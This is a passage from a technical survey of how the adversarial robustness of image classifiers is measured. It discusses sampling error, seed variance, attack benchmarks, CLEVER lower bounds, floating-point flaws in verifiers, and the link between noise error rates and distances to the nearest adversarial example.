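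In this experiment, net and relu_4_1024 have equal margins at σ = 5%, so someone comparing only margins would consider them equally good. At ε = 0.04, however, one has a robust accuracy of about 40% and the other about 72%.

### Sampling error

Any measured curve would change somewhat with a different set of test inputs. For a frequency φ measured on n inputs, the standard error is

√( φ(1 − φ) / n ),

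and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side. If 300 of 1,000 inputs fail, the measured frequency is 30% and the interval runs from about 27% to 33%. With 10,000 inputs it would be about 29% to 31%. For network A's three failures in ten, an exact calculation gives an interval from 7% to 65%, so the example could not support any conclusion about A's performance on new inputs.

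These intervals apply to one threshold chosen in advance. A band that contains the whole true curve with 95% confidence has to be wider, about 4.3 percentage points on either side for 1,000 inputs. If two curves cross but stay within a few points of each other, the crossing may be due to chance.

Testing both networks on the same inputs makes a comparison more precise. Suppose two networks have adversarial frequencies of 30% and 33% on 1,000 inputs. If each network had its own sample, the 3-point difference would have a margin of error of about 4 points. But suppose they share a sample in which 45 inputs are fragile only for the second network and 15 only for the first. The other inputs give the same result for both networks and cancel out, so the margin of error is only about 1.5 points and the difference is significant. The gain in precision is larger when the networks have more of their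 fragile inputs in common.

### Variation between training runs

A confidence interval over inputs describes one trained network. A claim that one training method is better than another also has to allow for randomness in training, such as the random initial weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in the *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator. They stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per query, and counted the images on which it could prove the network robust.

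| ε | Mean share certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The ten networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At ε = 0.007, the standard deviation of the certified share was about 500 times as large.

This is partly because the curve is very steep here. The mean share falls by 59 points between 0.006 and 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001, so a standard deviation of 29 points corresponds to a horizontal shift of only about 0.001, roughly one seventh of ε. A quantile such as the median certified radius would vary far less between these networks than the share certified at one threshold.

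Much of the variation between seeds may also come from how easy the resulting networks are to verify. Le and Cao count an image as certified only if the proof succeeds within five minutes. The ordinary MNIST networks that Bosman and colleagues measured had average distances of about 0.03 or more, several times the values of ε in the table. The architectures differ, and the pixel scales may too, but many of the uncertified images probably have no adversarial example within 0.007.

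On a second task, detecting frost in pictures of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation was about 5 to 6 points at most values of ε and 11.8 points at the highest. Le and Cao also tested whether a seed that gives an unusually high certified share on some images does so on others. They split the 100 images into halves and correlated the networks' results on the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.97 for MNIST but as low as 0.31 for the Mars pictures. They conclude that choosing the best seed may not help on new data. The low figure may partly reflect small samples, because with only 50 images in each half, chance can produce differences about as large as those between the Mars networks.

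Le and Cao compared their results with 11 papers that claim improvements in certified robustness. None reported confidence intervals, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points, less than the largest standard deviation on either data set. This is a good reason to ask for repeated training runs, but the improvements may still be real. The ten MNIST networks were not specially trained for robustness, and results may vary less between seeds for methods designed to make proofs easy.

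Comparing two methods at such a steep part of the curve also takes many runs. With a standard deviation of 29 points, the difference between the methods has a standard error of 41 points if each is run once and 13 points if each is run ten times, so even ten runs per method would be too few to detect a 10-point improvement.

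## Whether the computed distances can be trusted

Adversarial frequency, the mean minimum distance and the robustness margin all depend on estimates of ρ, which attacks overestimate and sound verifiers underestimate. When the two estimates are far apart, as they were for Bosman and colleagues' PGD-trained traffic-sign network, one can't tell from them alone which is closer to ρ. If the network is small enough, a complete verifier can compute ρ exactly.

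### Attack distances and exact minima

Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill made this comparison in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They used an MNIST network with 72 hidden neurons and 97% accuracy. For each of ten test images, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network assign each of the nine wrong labels, 90 searches in all. Carlini and Wagner's attack supplied a first adversarial example for each search. Reluplex, an early complete verifier, then narrowed the interval containing the true minimum until it was less than 0.001 wide, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They repeated the searches on a version of the network trained adversarially on PGD examples.

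The table covers only the searches that finished. The gap is an average over searches, so it differs from the gap between the two average distances.

| Network and norm | Searches finished | Attack's distance | Exact distance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
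| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

For the ℓ∞ norm, 35 searches finished on both networks, and adversarial training raised their average exact distance 4.2-fold, from 0.039 to 0.165. The attack's gap was 12.3% before training and 11.2% after it. The gap would have grown if training had only made the network resistant to this kind of attack, as in the overfitting that Bastani and colleagues found. So on this network, adversarial training moved most adversarial examples further away, but in 7 of the 35 searches it brought them closer, by an average of 12.8%.

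The average gap was 12%, but in many searches the exact distance was 30% or 40% below the attack's. These larger errors tended to affect the same image under several target labels. For one picture of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact distances were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's. Gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled on a more distant one. A small initial step in the right direction corrected this, but random initial steps did not help much. Restarting an attack from random points, a common precaution, may therefore fail to remove such errors.

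The searches that finished were probably the easier ones. On the ordinary network, the attack's average ℓ∞ distance was 0.042 for finished searches and about 0.078 for unfinished ones. Including the unfinished searches lowers the reported gap to 6.0%, but only because Reluplex ran out of time before it could reduce the attack's distance as far as possible.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that the method is too slow for large networks and that later exact methods are more efficient. Results from one of these, the mixed-integer program for single inputs, showed that an attack can miss far more failures at a large ε than at a small one.

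### Comparing attacks with the best known distance

Researchers can't feasibly compute exact distances for larger networks, but they can still compare attacks with each other. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks. The implementations came from six software libraries and from the attacks' original authors. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. For attacks that need a fixed ε, the benchmark searched for the smallest ε at which they succeeded.

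The smallest distance that any attack finds for an image serves as the best known distance d\*. Let ε₀ be the largest d\* among the images that the network labels correctly. An attack that finds distances d then receives the score

optimality = (ε₀ − average of min(d, ε₀)) / (ε₀ − average of d\*).

Cinà and colleagues define this using areas under the robust accuracy curve, which gives the same result. An attack that always matches the best known distance scores 100%, and one that finds no adversarial example within ε₀ scores 0%. The final score is an average over networks.

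An attack that overestimates every distance by 12% would score 87% on network A but 59% on network B, because B's distances lie close together and those below ε₀ are only slightly below it. The score can therefore rank attacks on the same networks, but it isn't a percentage error in ρ and doesn't show how far to correct a published distance.

These are some of the results on CIFAR-10. ART and Foolbox are two of the libraries.

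| Norm | Attack | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD, original code | 97.5% |
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD, ART | 77.5% |
| ℓ∞ | Fast gradient sign method | 62.9% |
| ℓ∞ | DeepFool, Foolbox | 46.8% |
| ℓ2 | Auto-PGD, original code | 92.9% |
| ℓ2 | Fast minimum-norm attack | 90.8% |
| ℓ2 | DeepFool, Foolbox | 40.6% |
| ℓ1 | Auto-PGD, original code | 90.9% |
| ℓ1 | Auto-PGD, ART | 25.6% |

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD for a fixed ε, but it does at least as well here as the fast minimum-norm attack. DeepFool does badly, so the average distances it gives may be far too large.

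Two programs that supposedly run the same attack can also give very different distances. ART's Auto-PGD restarts five times by default instead of once, so under the ℓ1 norm it used up its passes before trying smaller values of ε. On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm, the original Auto-PGD code scored 39.1% and the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. The original code used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used the difference of logits ratio, which doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

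Some attack implementations don't work correctly. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because it could replace the whole image. But Foolbox's version of the BB attack succeeded on only 38% to 43% of the CIFAR-10 images. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made several attacks crash.

The limit of 2,000 passes puts slow attacks at a disadvantage. Most implementations of Carlini and Wagner's attack take 10,000 steps by default, and Cinà and colleagues had to cut that number to fit the limit. The attack's score of 62.5% under the ℓ∞ norm is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do with more passes.

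No attack scored 100% in any norm, which supports combining several, as AutoAttack does. But even the best known distance is only an upper bound on ρ. All the attacks in the benchmark follow gradients, and if they all stop at the same local minimum, as Carlini and Wagner's attack did on the picture of the 9, the benchmark gives them all the top score for a distance that is too large. New attacks can reveal such errors. The 2024 attack σ-zero, which minimises the number of input values changed, scored 98.4% on CIFAR-10, while the fast minimum-norm attack scored 85.3%, so the older attack's estimates of the minimum number of changes were often too high.

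### CLEVER's estimate of a lower bound

Verifiers cannot provide useful lower bounds for most large networks. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed to estimate one instead. Their score, CLEVER, uses the steepest slope of the network near the input. Let g(x) be the lead of the top label over a rival, and suppose that within a radius R this lead never shrinks by more than L per unit of distance. It then cannot reach zero before a distance of

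min( g(x) / L, R ).

The smallest of these values over all rivals is a lower bound on ρ. L is the *local Lipschitz constant*, the largest norm of the gradient of g within R. The gradient is measured in the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 changes and in the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ changes. In the two-pixel example with a lead of 35 and slopes of 3 and 4, L is 3 + 4 = 7 for ℓ∞ changes, so the bound is 35/7 = 5, which equals ρ.

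The bound can be loose when the slope varies. In the earlier one-pixel network with a ReLU unit, the lead starts at 24, rises by 1 per step for the first 10 steps of brightening, and then falls by 17 per step. The true ρ is 12. With R = 20, L is 17 and the bound is 24/17, or about 1.4, because the formula applies the steepest slope to the whole distance. With R = 10, L is 1 and the bound is 10.

Nobody can check the gradient at every point of the ball, so Weng and colleagues sample it. For each image and rival label, they:

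1. draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points within R and compute the gradient at each point;
2. keep the largest gradient norm from each batch;
3. fit a *reverse Weibull* distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to these 500 maxima;
4. use that upper limit as L.

The third step relies on *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maxima and minima. It uses the theorem that if the maxima of ever larger batches, suitably rescaled, approach a distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues choose the reverse Weibull family because L is finite. If the batch maxima cluster just below 7, for example, the fit might give 7.1 as the estimate of L.

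For the ℓ2 norm, the next table compares CLEVER with the average distance that Carlini and Wagner's attack found on 100 test images per data set. *Defensive distillation* retrains a network on output probabilities instead of plain labels, and *bounded ReLU* caps the output of each unit.

| Network | Attack's distance | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.113 | 0.819 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.500 | 0.721 |
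| MNIST, convolutional, distilled | 1.548 | 0.865 |
| MNIST, convolutional, bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, distilled | 0.285 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 |

The CLEVER scores lie below the attack's distances, as a lower bound should, and rank the three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks in the same order. On MNIST, the undefended convolutional network ranks second by the attack's distances but last by CLEVER. Weng and colleagues take the bounded ReLU version's higher CLEVER score as a sign of greater robustness, but the attack found closer adversarial examples for it than for the undefended network.

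Other results in the same paper show that the score is not always a lower bound. On Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network, 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target label, had an ℓ2 score larger than the distance to an adversarial example that the attack had already found. On two other ImageNet networks, at most 4% of images did. On the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score for the most likely wrong label was 0.599, more than twice the attack's average distance of 0.262.

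Weng and colleagues tested how well the reverse Weibull distribution fits the sampled maxima, and for nearly every image they found no significant departure from it. This supports using the distribution for the slopes they sampled, but the test cannot detect a small, steeper region that all the samples missed.

### Goodfellow's objection

Goodfellow (2018) argued in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that gradient masking can mislead CLEVER, just as it misleads the attacks CLEVER was meant to replace. A network's gradients are masked when they give no useful direction for finding adversarial examples that do exist. The problem was common at the time, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of the defences at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, relied on it.

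Goodfellow's example rounds every pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255 before passing it to an undefended network. This barely changes an ordinary digital picture and leaves the network about as easy to fool as before. But the rounded value is constant between multiples of 1/255 and jumps only at those multiples. A random point almost never falls exactly on a jump, so CLEVER measures a gradient of zero at every sample. It therefore treats the output as constant and gives the highest possible score, R.

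Strictly, CLEVER's theory excludes this network because a jump has no finite L. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp, whose slope is finite. The samples will still miss the ramps if they are narrow enough, but on an MNIST image with 784 pixels, 512,000 samples would probably miss them all only if the ramps took up less than about one 400-millionth of each step. Such ramps are possible in theory, but a practical defence would more likely use plain rounding.

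Goodfellow's second argument concerns ordinary networks. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so any output that changes at all does so in tiny jumps, and the conditions of the theory never hold exactly. This usually does little harm, but a *sigmoid* unit, whose output levels off for large inputs, can become so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. CLEVER, which only estimates a bound, then gives a high score without warning, and the user cannot tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

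### The reply

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, answer that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their own network works. Such a designer can compute gradients as if the rounding step left its input unchanged. This technique, *backward pass differentiable approximation*, runs the picture through the rounding step and then measures the gradient of the rest of the network. They add that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids flat regions in the softmax, and that sampling many random points helps it escape small regions with misleading gradients.

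They tested the technique on 100 ImageNet pictures and a 121-layer network with two kinds of preprocessing. One kept only the top three of the eight bits that encode each colour value, and the other applied JPEG compression. These are the average ℓ2 scores for three choices of target label:

| Preprocessing | Most likely wrong label | Random label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
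| Three bits | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

The preprocessing lowered the scores by 19% to 28%, so it no longer made the network appear more robust. This answers the staircase example only for users who know the staircase is there. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if users knew about such a problem and removed it. The reply includes no way to detect masking the designer did not intend, so it does not resolve his objection about silent failures.

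The technique also loses the theoretical guarantee, because it measures the slope of a different function from the one the network computes. Keeping three bits turns a colour value of 31 into 0 and leaves 32 unchanged, so a change of one step becomes a change of 32 steps inside the network. The approximated gradient does not reflect this jump, so the true ρ could be much smaller than the score.

The same paper introduces a second version of CLEVER for networks with smooth units. It uses the slope b at the input itself and an estimate a of the greatest curvature nearby. If the lead is g, the estimated bound is

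(−b + √(b² + 2ag)) / a,

again limited to R. On a CIFAR-10 network, its average was 0.051 for the least likely label, compared with 0.057 for the original score and 0.310 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The curvature estimate also comes from random samples, so it can miss a sharply curved region.

Neither version can certify an input. The figures for Inception-v3 show this even without deliberate masking. CLEVER may still help find networks worth closer study, since a score far below the distance an attack finds may mean that a better attack exists, though it may also mean only that the bound is loose.

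### Proofs and floating-point arithmetic

A verifier's proof can also be wrong for the network that someone runs, because computers round the result of each operation. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 after adding 1 therefore gives 0, while subtracting it first gives 1. Different processors and software libraries may add a layer's terms in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different logits on two machines.

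Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point error. For an existing network, they efficiently found inputs for which a complete verifier's claims of robustness were false. They also constructed networks whose architecture and weights make an incomplete verifier return wrong results. They conclude that a verifier must model rounding exactly or allow for it conservatively, both in the network and in its own calculations.

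Jia and Rinard's counterexamples for existing networks lie close to synthetic inputs, not test images. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports a more direct failure, an adversarial example within the certified radius of an unaltered test image. It mentions replacing floating-point calculations with interval arithmetic as one remedy. It also notes that verifiers designed for floating-point networks may not work for *quantised* ones, which store weights and signals at low precision to save memory and time.

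In an ordinary network, rounding should barely affect the distance. If rounding changes the lead by 0.0001 and the lead shrinks by 3 per brightness step, the boundary moves by about 0.00003 steps, which is too little to matter for a mean distance or, in most cases, an adversarial frequency. But even a shift this small can make a claim of absolute safety false, and a dishonest supplier could design a network in which rounding errors grow much larger.

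### Bounds that hold with high probability

Some methods, such as randomised smoothing, accept a small chance of error in exchange for larger certified radii. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) aim for a similar guarantee without changing the classifier, using a method called PT-LiRPA.

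Verifiers that replace ReLU units with straight lines, as Fast-Lin does, give loose bounds if the ranges they compute for the units are too wide. PT-LiRPA runs the network on random inputs from the ball, records the smallest and largest value at each unit, and widens this range by a safety margin. An existing verifier then uses these ranges in place of its own. For a small example network with two inputs, the methods give these limits on the output:

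| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −33.0 | 18.9 |
| Interval arithmetic | −56 | 32 |
| CROWN, a standard verifier | −42 | 24.3 |
| CROWN with PT-LiRPA | −34.9 | 24.3 |

The margin is necessary because samples alone can show only how common larger or smaller values are. After 4,603 random inputs, one can be 99% confident that at most 0.1% of the ball would push a unit above the largest value seen. (Marzari and colleagues apply this formula to both ends of the range at once, which would take about 6,600 inputs.) An adversarial example could lie in the remaining 0.1%, so this guarantee would cover the share of perturbations, not ρ.

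To cover the whole ball, Marzari and colleagues turn to extreme value theory, as CLEVER does. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the two smallest values seen at a unit, they set its lower limit to

Y₁ − (Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−a) − 1),

where p is the accepted probability of error and a describes how quickly values thin out towards the minimum. A smaller p gives a wider margin.

PT-LiRPA's radii were up to 3.31 times as large as those from earlier probabilistic methods and up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case verifiers. It also gave answers for some difficult tasks from the verification competition on which ordinary verifiers had failed. But a larger radius is an improvement only if it is still below ρ, so the value of these results depends on the stated confidence of at least 99%.

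That confidence doesn't follow from the paper's theory, which gives a confidence of at least 1 − 2mp for a network with m units. The experiments use p = 0.01 on networks with 1,024 units per layer, so 2mp is more than 20 and the formula gives no guarantee. For 99% confidence with 1,024 units, p would have to be about 0.000005. In a test on one MNIST network, PT-LiRPA's limits were tighter than those of α-CROWN, a worst-case verifier, for p from 0.2 down to 0.005, but they became looser as p fell further towards 0.001. The advantage would probably disappear at the p needed for 99% confidence.

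Random inputs also rarely come near a unit's extreme values when there are many pixels. For example, a unit that adds up 784 pixels with equal weights has its highest value when every pixel is at its upper limit, but random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out. Even 350,000 samples would reach only about a tenth of the largest possible change, and the margin, which is calculated from the spacing of a few extreme samples, would have to cover the rest.

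The results may still be more reliable than these calculations suggest. The formula 1 − 2mp adds up the risks for all units as if any single error would invalidate the result, and the verifier's last step still assumes the worst input in the ball. On the MNIST network, an exact solver confirmed that PT-LiRPA's limits contained the true range of all ten logits. The check covered only one perturbed image, so it cannot establish a failure rate below 1%.

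### Which errors affect which measure

An error in ρ can badly distort one measure and leave another unchanged. The table shows how a single overestimate would affect the results for network A, whose three smallest distances are 2, 4 and 19 and whose largest is 43.

| Error | Frequency at 20 | Mean distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 25.0 | 2 |
| 19 measured as 21 | 20% | 25.2 | 2 |
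| 43 measured as 63 | 30% | 27.0 | 2 |
| 2 measured as 6 | 30% | 25.4 | 4 |

An error in a computed distance changes adversarial frequency only if it moves that distance across ε, so an error of 2 steps near the threshold matters more than one of 20 steps far above it. Every error changes the mean distance in proportion to its size. The smallest distance depends only on the most fragile input, so a single mistake there can double it. The maximum perturbation bound Φ is even more sensitive to error, because one overlooked input anywhere in the input space can make it too large.

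An attack that is equally inaccurate on two networks can still reverse their ranking by adversarial frequency. At ε = 17, the true frequency is 20% for A and 30% for B. If an attack overestimates every distance by 12%, A's frequency remains 20%, but B's falls to 10% because only its input at 15 still appears to fail. The same error multiplies both mean distances by 1.12, so their order doesn't change. The ranking by mean distance can reverse when the attack does worse on one network than on the other, as with gradient masking. If the attack were exact on A and overestimated B's distances by 40%, B's mean would appear to be 27.4, and B would wrongly appear more robust than A.

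Publishing both a lower and an upper bound on the distance guards against ranking networks wrongly. If one network's average certified radius exceeds another's average attack distance on the same inputs, the first network has the larger mean distance, however inaccurate the attack was. The same reasoning applies to adversarial frequency at a given ε. When the intervals between the bounds overlap, the ranking remains uncertain.

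Certificates that hold only with high probability need a lower error probability when they are used to report a minimum than when they are used to report an average. Suppose each of 1,000 certificates has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. About ten will be wrong, which changes the certified share of inputs by about one percentage point. But the chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.004%. To be 99% confident in the smallest certified radius, a tester would need an error probability of about one in 100,000 for each input.

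## How the nearest distance and the share of errors are related

If the share of errors determined the distance ρ to the nearest adversarial example, researchers could replace attacks and verifiers with plain sampling. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the two are closely linked, and that the errors a network makes under noise already imply nearby adversarial examples. Researchers who measure error shares usually treat the two as separate. How closely they are linked depends mainly on the shape of the boundary between labels. Distances below use the ℓ2 norm and pixel values from 0 to 1 unless stated otherwise.

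### A single flat boundary

Suppose that a flat boundary lies at distance r from an image, so that ρ = r, and that every point beyond it is an error. Let w be the direction that leads straight to the boundary, written as n numbers with w₁² + … + w_n² = 1. A perturbation δ causes an error if it moves the image more than r in this direction, that is, if

w₁δ₁ + … + w_nδ_n > r.

Gaussian noise gives every δᵢ an independent normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The weighted sum is then also normal, with variance σ²(w₁² + … + w_n²) = σ². The error share is therefore

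s = F(−r/σ),

where F(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z.

The number of pixel values n has no effect on this share, but it does affect the length of the noise, which is about σ√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.54:

| Distance r to the boundary | Error share at σ = 0.1 | Length of the noise divided by r |
|---|---|---|
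| 0.1 | 16% | 55 |
| 0.23 | 1% | 24 |
| 0.5 | 3 in 10 million | 11 |
| 1.0 | 8 in 10²⁴ | 5.5 |

At r = 0.5, the noise is eleven times as long as the perturbation an attacker needs, but it almost never causes an error because nearly all of its length runs parallel to the boundary. An adversarial example can therefore be very close even when the share of errors is tiny. This is why a network can keep its label under almost all random perturbations while an attack succeeds on every image, as happened in PRBench.

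No feasible number of samples at σ = 0.1 could distinguish a distance of 0.5 from a distance of 1. Stronger noise can, because at σ = 0.4 the shares are 11% and 0.6%. If the boundary is flat, either share gives the distance through

r = σ · q(1 − s),

where q is the inverse of F. Randomised smoothing uses the same formula for its certified radius.

### Random directions and random subspaces

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) study how far one must move in a random direction before the label changes. If the boundary is flat, a step in a random direction in d dimensions typically covers only about 1/√d of its length toward the boundary, so the distance is about √d times the nearest distance. For their ImageNet networks, √d is roughly 400. The table above shows the same relation, since noise of length r√d has σ = r, where the error share reaches 16%.

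If an attacker can combine m random directions in the most harmful way, the distance required to cause an error is about √(d/m) · ρ, where d is the number of input dimensions and ρ is the distance to the nearest adversarial example. With m equal to a hundredth of d, the attacker needs a perturbation about ten times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation, which can still be too small to notice.

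Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. With m = d/100, the distances were on average 4% to 10% larger than predicted, which is a close match. However, m was still about 8 on MNIST and 1,500 on ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't test a single random direction (m = 1). They searched with a method similar to DeepFool, which often overestimates distances, but some of that error should cancel in a ratio of two distances.

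Their theorem also covers boundaries that curve slightly, provided that at every point a large ball fits against the boundary on either side without crossing it. For m = d/100, the ball's radius must be at least about 500 times ρ, and for smaller m it must be larger. Fawzi and colleagues supported this condition by drawing two-dimensional sections of the boundary, because the curvature was too hard to estimate. The boundary of a ReLU network has creases, where no such ball fits, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to these networks. The measurements suggest that the creases reduce the prediction's accuracy only slightly.

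### From errors under noise to nearby errors

The *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* gives a converse that holds for a boundary of any shape. It resembles the fact that, among all fields of a given area, a circular one needs the shortest fence. Among all sets that the noise hits with the same probability as the set of all errors, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when extended by a distance t in every direction.

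For a half-space with error share s, the boundary lies at distance σ · q(1 − s) from the image. Extending the half-space by t moves the boundary to σ · q(1 − s) − t. For any error set with share s, therefore,

Pr[ a noisy copy lies within t of an error ] ≥ F( t/σ − q(1 − s) ).

When t = σ · q(1 − s), the right-hand side is F(0), which equals one half. If the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 of an error. Doubling t shows that at least 99% lie within 0.47.

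Conversely, to keep half of the noisy copies more than 0.5 from any error, a network may misclassify at most 3 in 10 million of them. Networks are far less accurate than this. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise of σ up to 0.15. At σ = 0.15, it correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. If a network misclassifies 22.5% of an image's noisy copies at that noise level, at least half of the copies lie within 0.11 of an error.

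The inequality concerns the noisy copies and doesn't give ρ for the original image. Suppose a network is correct everywhere within 5.71 of an image and wrong everywhere beyond. At σ = 0.1, the lengths of the noise vectors cluster so tightly around 5.54 that only 1% exceed 5.71, so the error share is 1%. Half of the noisy copies are less than 0.2 from an error, but ρ is 5.71. Adding a tiny region of errors right next to the image would reduce ρ almost to zero without noticeably changing the error share. An error share of 1% can therefore occur with any ρ from nearly 0 to 5.71.

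### Measurements on trained networks

Ford and colleagues tested where real networks fall within this range. They used three CIFAR-10 networks (one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training and one trained on images with Gaussian noise) and two ImageNet networks (one with ordinary training and one trained on noisy images). For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, this error would be 2.33σ from the image.

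They plotted medians for groups of 50 images, and most lay close to this line. They conclude that adversarial examples are about as near as one should expect given the errors under noise. However, the medians don't show differences between images, and the attack can overestimate ρ and searched only up to a distance of 1.

The formula fits two of the paper's individual images less well. A CIFAR-10 network labelled 0.21% of the noisy copies of one image "frog" at σ = 0.04. From that share, the formula predicts a distance of 0.115 to the boundary, but a targeted attack found an error at 0.159. The paper gives a prediction of 0.081, which would correspond to a share of 2.1%. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08, which implies a distance of 0.25. The targeted attack found an error at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found the label "indri"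 at 0.024. If the boundary were flat and that close, the network would label 38% of the noisy copies "indri".

They also ran PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each image. For all five networks, the median distance to an error was close to the maximum that the isoperimetric inequality allows. Networks with these error shares could therefore be only slightly more robust around noisy images, unless PGD greatly overestimated the distances.

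Adversarial training and training on noise each improved both measures. Adversarial training increased the distance more, while training on noise increased the tolerated σ more. This agrees only partly with Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, where training on noise gave little protection against attacks.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measured the distance from images of random pixels and from natural images, rather than from noisy copies, to the region of a particular class. Across models, the two distances were strongly correlated, with the distance from natural images slightly smaller. This supports using random starting points to compare models, but it doesn't test the formula for the error share.

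### Curved boundaries and several boundaries

Even slight curvature can change the error share enormously, because noise moves an image in thousands of directions at once. Suppose the boundary bends away from the image with curvature k in each of the n − 1 directions along it. A sideways movement of length u in one of these directions then puts the boundary about ku²/2 further away. Noise moves the image by about σ in every direction, so the total is roughly

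(n − 1) · k · σ² / 2.

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.1, a curvature of k = 0.01 (a radius of 100) changes the distance the noise has to cover by about 0.15. Consider three boundaries whose nearest point is at the same distance from the image, ρ = 0.5. If the boundary is flat, the error share is 3 in 10 million. If it bends away from the image, the noise has to cover about 0.65, and the share falls to 3 in 100 billion. If it bends toward the image by the same amount, the share rises to about 3 in 10,000.

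Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured this curvature for CIFAR-10 networks in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. Near test images, the boundaries of ordinarily trained networks bent away from the image on average, and adversarial training made them flatter. The flat formula should therefore overestimate the error share at a given ρ for an ordinarily trained network.

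Paiton and colleagues also searched for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close, on 100 test images. The distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, which they take as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points. It is also evidence against a single flat boundary, because at least one of 50 perpendicular directions would then need a perturbation √50 (about 7) times as long as ρ. They describe the boundary as only marginally further away throughout a large subspace.

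In Ford and colleagues' measurements, the adversarially trained network deviated most from the formula for a flat boundary, even though adversarial training flattens the boundary. Its nearest errors were further away than the formula predicts. This may be because several boundaries surround each image. If nine rival labels each had a flat boundary at the same distance, an error share of 1% would leave about 0.11% for each, and the distance would be 3.06σ instead of 2.33σ. Paiton and colleagues' finding that adversarial training usually increases the number of different wrong labels near an image fits this explanation. PGD may also have overestimated the distances more for this network than for the others. Measuring curvature, distance and error share on the same images would help to separate these causes.

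### Other norms and other disturbances

The link between noise and distance is specific to ℓ2. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance to the flat boundary is

r / ( |w₁| + … + |w_n| ).

The sum in the denominator can be anything from 1, if only one pixel value matters, to √n, if they all matter equally. With r = 0.5 and 3,072 values, the ℓ∞ distance can then be anywhere from 2.3 to 127.5 brightness steps, while the error share under Gaussian noise stays at 3 in 10 million. So a network could become much more robust to ℓ∞ perturbations without making fewer errors under noise.

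An adversarially trained MNIST network was correct on 78.2% of images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the network having learned to threshold pixel values. If the threshold is 0.5, for example, a change of 0.3 can't turn a black pixel white, but Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of black pixels over the threshold.

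This exception weakens their proposal to use noise as a check on new defences. They tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and reduced colour depth, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. The check takes little computation and doesn't rely on gradients, and it would have exposed these defences. But it would also have cast doubt on the MNIST network, whose robustness to small ℓ∞ changes was real.

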